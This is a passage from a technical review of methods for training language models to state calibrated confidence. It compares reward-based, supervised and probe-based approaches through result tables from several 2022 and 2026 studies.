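Damani and colleagues' reward is 0 for any answer with a stated confidence of 0, whether the answer is correct or wrong. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) argues that this overlap may make learning unstable. It proposes a reward of at least 1 for a correct answer and at most 0 for a wrong one, with separate weights for the calibration terms on correct and wrong answers. If both terms are squared errors, the weights must be equal for a model to do best by stating its actual probability of being correct. With twice the weight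 on wrong answers, a model with an even chance of being right would do best by stating a confidence of one third.

### An early supervised experiment

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022, *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence by giving it examples to imitate. They used 21 types of arithmetic task, divided into sub-tasks by features such as the number of digits. The confidence label for each answer was GPT-3's accuracy on its sub-task. If GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong, even the correct answer "10 × 10 = 100" got a low-confidence label.

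They trained the model on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, then tested it on multiplication and division and on questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime below 208. The calibration error in the table is an ECE with the same number of answers in each bin. The constant is the single confidence value that had the best Brier score on the training questions.

| Confidence | Several correct answers: Brier | Calibration error | Multiplication and division: Brier | Calibration error |
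|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, after training | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Token probability, untrained | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| P(True), after training | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Constant | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that stated confidence generalised well to both test sets. Their results support this for questions with several correct answers. On multiplication and division, however, stated confidence had a Brier score no better than that of assigning every answer the same confidence, and it had the worst calibration of the four methods compared.

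Even the good result is mostly an improvement in calibration. The constant did badly on questions with several correct answers because GPT-3 was much more accurate on them than on the training questions. Subtracting the square of the constant's calibration error from its Brier score shows that a constant at the right level would have scored 0.244, not far above the trained model's 0.220. All answers within a sub-task also had the same label, so the labels gave the model no reason to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

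### Reinforcement learning with a calibration reward

Damani and colleagues tested their reward by training Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with none, one or both of its relevant paragraphs removed. They then tested the model on new questions of the same kind and on six other datasets. They also trained a model with the standard correctness reward and tried four ways of getting confidence estimates from it.

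| Confidence signal | HotpotQA: ECE | AUROC | Six other datasets: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, token probability | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Correctness reward, probe on the final layer | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Correctness reward, separate trained classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward, stated confidence | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

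The model trained only for correctness seems to have stated about 100 percent confidence every time. Its accuracy on HotpotQA was 63.0 percent, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, as a constant confidence of 1 would produce. The calibration reward removed nearly all of the calibration error on HotpotQA and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 62.1 percent.

It also taught the model to rank its answers, although on HotpotQA the other model's token probabilities ranked answers slightly better. Damani and colleagues write that token probability performed poorly, which is true of its calibration but not of its AUROC, the highest in the table. On the other datasets, where the questions were unfamiliar, the model's stated confidence still ranked answers with nearly the same AUROC, but it no longer matched the model's accuracy, and ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21.

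Damani and colleagues probed only the final layer, while Xi and colleagues got their best results from layers well before it, so the poor result from the first probe doesn't conflict with the stronger results from the others.

*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence a model states during its reasoning, before it gives the final number.

### Confidence values a model rarely tries

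Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values that the model tries. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "confidence prior" for the distribution of confidence values a model states before this training. In the three models the paper examined, fewer than 5 percent of responses to maths questions had a stated confidence below 0.5, and the values were concentrated near the top of the range for wrong answers too.

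Training with a Brier penalty is slow to teach a model to state a confidence that it rarely states. Suppose a model answers 30 percent of a group of questions correctly and states a confidence of either 0.9 or 0.3. The expected penalty is 0.57 for stating 0.9 and 0.21 for stating 0.3. The push towards 0.3 equals how often the model states 0.3, multiplied by how far the penalty for 0.3 is below the model's average penalty. If the model states 0.3 half the time, the push is 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09. If it states 0.3 only 2 percent of the time, the push is 0.02 × 0.35 = 0.007, about thirteen times weaker.

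Wang and colleagues' solution is CalibSFT, a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the outcome of that response. If the model gets a question right 20 percent of the time, a right answer gets a target of 0.6 and a wrong one gets 0.1, which keeps the average target at 0.2. They then select equal numbers of responses for each target value, so that low and high confidence are equally common in the training data. The model learns to state its confidence from all of the selected responses but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

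The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, trained on maths problems. The eight other datasets are mostly factual questions, including TriviaQA and PopQA.

| Training | Maths: ECE | AUROC | Other datasets: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Correctness reward | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Calibration reward | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
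| CalibSFT, then calibration reward | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

On the other datasets, CalibSFT alone nearly halved the ECE but lowered the AUROC. The model stated lower confidence, which better matched its accuracy on the harder questions, but its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well.

The combined training did best on every measure in the table, but it raised the AUROC by less on the factual questions (0.056) than on maths (0.144). CalibSFT also raised the AUROC of four other reinforcement learning methods, by 0.05 to 0.11 on maths and by 0.01 to 0.05 on the other datasets.

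Wang and colleagues also write that the calibration reward lowered ECE during training without improving AUROC. Their plot of the training run shows this, but in their final results AUROC on maths rose from 0.719 to 0.824 even without CalibSFT. A concentrated prior therefore seems to limit what the model learns without stopping it from learning to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

### The preregistered failure on Gemma 3 4B

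Supervised training can fail completely when it lacks low-confidence examples. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) set out a method and a rule for judging it before running the experiment. Gemma 3 4B answered each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times. The number of correct answers determined the training target, from 5 percent confidence for none to 95 percent for ten. Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions for which the model's most common answer was correct, to avoid teaching it false answers.

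This filter removed nearly all the low targets. After training, the AUROC of stated confidence on new TriviaQA questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2 to 49.6 percent, so the method failed by the rule set in advance.

Cacioli then trained the model on all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. This second experiment was exploratory, because Cacioli designed it after seeing why the first had failed. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets had an AUROC of 0.501, so the gain depended on the correct targets. Accuracy still fell to 49.7 percent. On MMLU, which wasn't in the training data, the AUROC rose much less, from 0.535 to 0.616.

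The model learned to almost always state a confidence of either 5 or 95 percent. Answers given at 5 percent were right 22.3 percent of the time, and those at 95 percent were right 77.1 percent of the time. Cacioli doesn't report an ECE, but these figures imply one of about 0.18. That is probably less than half the original model's error, since the original nearly always stated close to maximum confidence and was right 57 percent of the time.

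Cacioli compares the trained model's AUROC of 0.774 with 0.999 for repeated sampling, and concludes that training recovered about 77.5 percent of the available discrimination. But the sampling score is the number of the ten samples that matched the answer key, not a measure of how much the samples agreed with each other. A system answering a new question can't calculate this score, and a near-perfect AUROC is unsurprising when the score already contains the outcome it predicts.

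A fairer comparison is with signals that don't need the answer key for a new question. On the original model's answers, the uncertainty in its first-token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.701, and the best of six probes had 0.837. The trained model's stated confidence was between the two, but its answers differed from the original model's, so the figures don't cover exactly the same responses.

### Training the probabilities instead of the number

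Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compare three kinds of training in *Know When You're Wrong*, but they don't measure stated confidence. They use token probability for tasks with a fixed set of answers, and P(True) for maths and trivia, with "Yes" and "No" in place of "True" and "False". They trained Qwen3-4B on seven tasks and tested it on new questions from the same seven, so all the results are in-domain.

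| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised training improved calibration and discrimination. On TriviaQA, it lowered the ECE from 0.255 to 0.050 and raised the AUROC from 0.829 to 0.908.

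Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that reinforcement learning and preference training made confidence less reliable. Their results don't support this for reinforcement learning, which left the AUROC almost unchanged and slightly lowered the ECE. Preference training also lowered the ECE. Its average AUROC fell, but only because of GSM8K, where it dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. The average over the other six tasks was 0.81 before and after. The original model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so these tests can show the effect of additional reinforcement learning but not of the first round.

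Their theoretical argument is still useful. Suppose 60 percent of a group of similar answers are right. Supervised training on "Yes" and "No" labels has its lowest loss when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6. A reward for choosing the right label is highest when the model always chooses "Yes", so it pushes the probability towards 1. The correctness reward has the same problem, which a proper scoring rule would solve.

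They also tested whether better confidence helps a system decide when to retrieve documents for TriviaQA questions, with retrieval whenever confidence was below a threshold. For the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with retrieval only from 25 to 31 percent, because most of its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. After supervised training, the same change raised the share from 2 to 84 percent. At a threshold of 0.7, the trained model retrieved for 58 percent of questions and gained 18.8 points of accuracy, compared with 19.8 for always retrieving. Retrieving for the same number of randomly chosen questions should gain about 11 points.

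Most of this benefit came from being able to choose how often to retrieve. When each model retrieved for about 20 percent of questions, the original gained 7.9 points and the trained one gained 8.3. The trained model was therefore only slightly better at picking the questions that retrieval would help.

### Teaching a model to state a probe's score

Since probes often predict correctness better than stated confidence does, Xi and colleagues trained models to state a probe's score as their confidence. They sampled 20 responses to each TriviaQA training question and replaced the confidence in each response with the probe's score. In the York example, this changed the stated confidence from 85 to 66 and left the wrong answer unchanged. They used a second model to filter out responses whose wording no longer fitted the new number. They then fine-tuned the base model, the version before instruction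 training, on 10,000 of the remaining responses.

In a second version, the target for every response to a question was the average probe score for that question. In a third, the target was the share of sampled answers that were correct. The comparison also included ConfTuner, an existing method that trains the stated confidence directly on right-or-wrong labels with a Brier loss. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B, including the original probe's.

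| Confidence | TriviaQA: ECE | AUROC | Three other datasets: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the original model | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Trained on share of correct samples | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.913 | 0.125 | 0.815 |
| Trained on probe scores | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Trained on average probe scores | 0.012 | 0.930 | 0.099 | 0.785 |
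| Original probe | 0.015 | 0.948 | 0.056 | 0.814 |

On the three datasets that weren't in the training data, fine-tuning on responses labeled with probe scores reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 0.542 to 0.113 and raised its AUROC by 0.068. The calibration gain came from the new labels, since a model fine-tuned on the same kind of responses with the original numbers still had an ECE of 0.522.

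ConfTuner had a slightly higher ECE on these datasets than the model trained on probe scores, but a better AUROC and a better Brier score (0.136 compared with 0.147), so training on a probe isn't clearly the best method. ConfTuner was less consistent, however. About 22 percent of responses also mentioned a confidence in the chain of thought, and in 28 percent of those, ConfTuner's final number differed from the earlier one by more than 20 points, compared with 0.1 percent for the model trained on probe scores.

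Surprisingly, the share of correct samples was a worse training label than the probe's score, even though it more accurately estimated how often the model would get each training question right. Xi and colleagues tested why by combining the two labels. Combining the probe's ranking of the responses with the sample share's values gave an out-of-domain ECE of 0.145, while combining the sample share's ranking with the probe's values gave 0.233, so the probe's advantage came mostly from its ranking. Their explanation is that the probe's score depends on information in the model's hidden state, which the model can learn to use on new questions. If the hidden state doesn't reflect a difference in accuracy, the model can only memorise that difference for each training question.

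### Whether the trained model can match the probe

On TriviaQA, the trained model's stated confidence had an AUROC about 0.02 lower than the probe's and, with average scores as targets, about the same ECE. On the other factual datasets, it kept most of the probe's ranking ability but had about twice its ECE. The comparison isn't exact because the probe scored the original model's answers, while the trained model wrote new ones, which were right slightly more often.

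On multiple-choice questions, the trained model's stated confidence matched or beat its teacher, the probe. On MMLU, which supplied the training questions in this test, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.854, compared with 0.030 and 0.857 for the probe. On the harder MMLU-Pro, stated confidence had the lower ECE (0.058 against 0.089) and the higher AUROC (0.843 against 0.828).

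A model trained on a probe's scores can outperform the probe if some of the probe's errors are random, because training on thousands of scores averages them out. Consistent with this, the trained model's confidence varied less than the probe's score when only the order of an MMLU-Pro question's answer options changed (a standard deviation of 0.043, compared with 0.066).

Averaging can't remove an error that the probe makes consistently. The model trained on one average score per question did at least as well as the model trained on a score for each response, although its targets contained no information about which response to a question was right. Both seem to have learned mainly how likely the model is to know the answer. Like the probe's score, the trained models' stated confidence stayed high when Qwen3-14B chose the same wrong option regardless of the order of the options.
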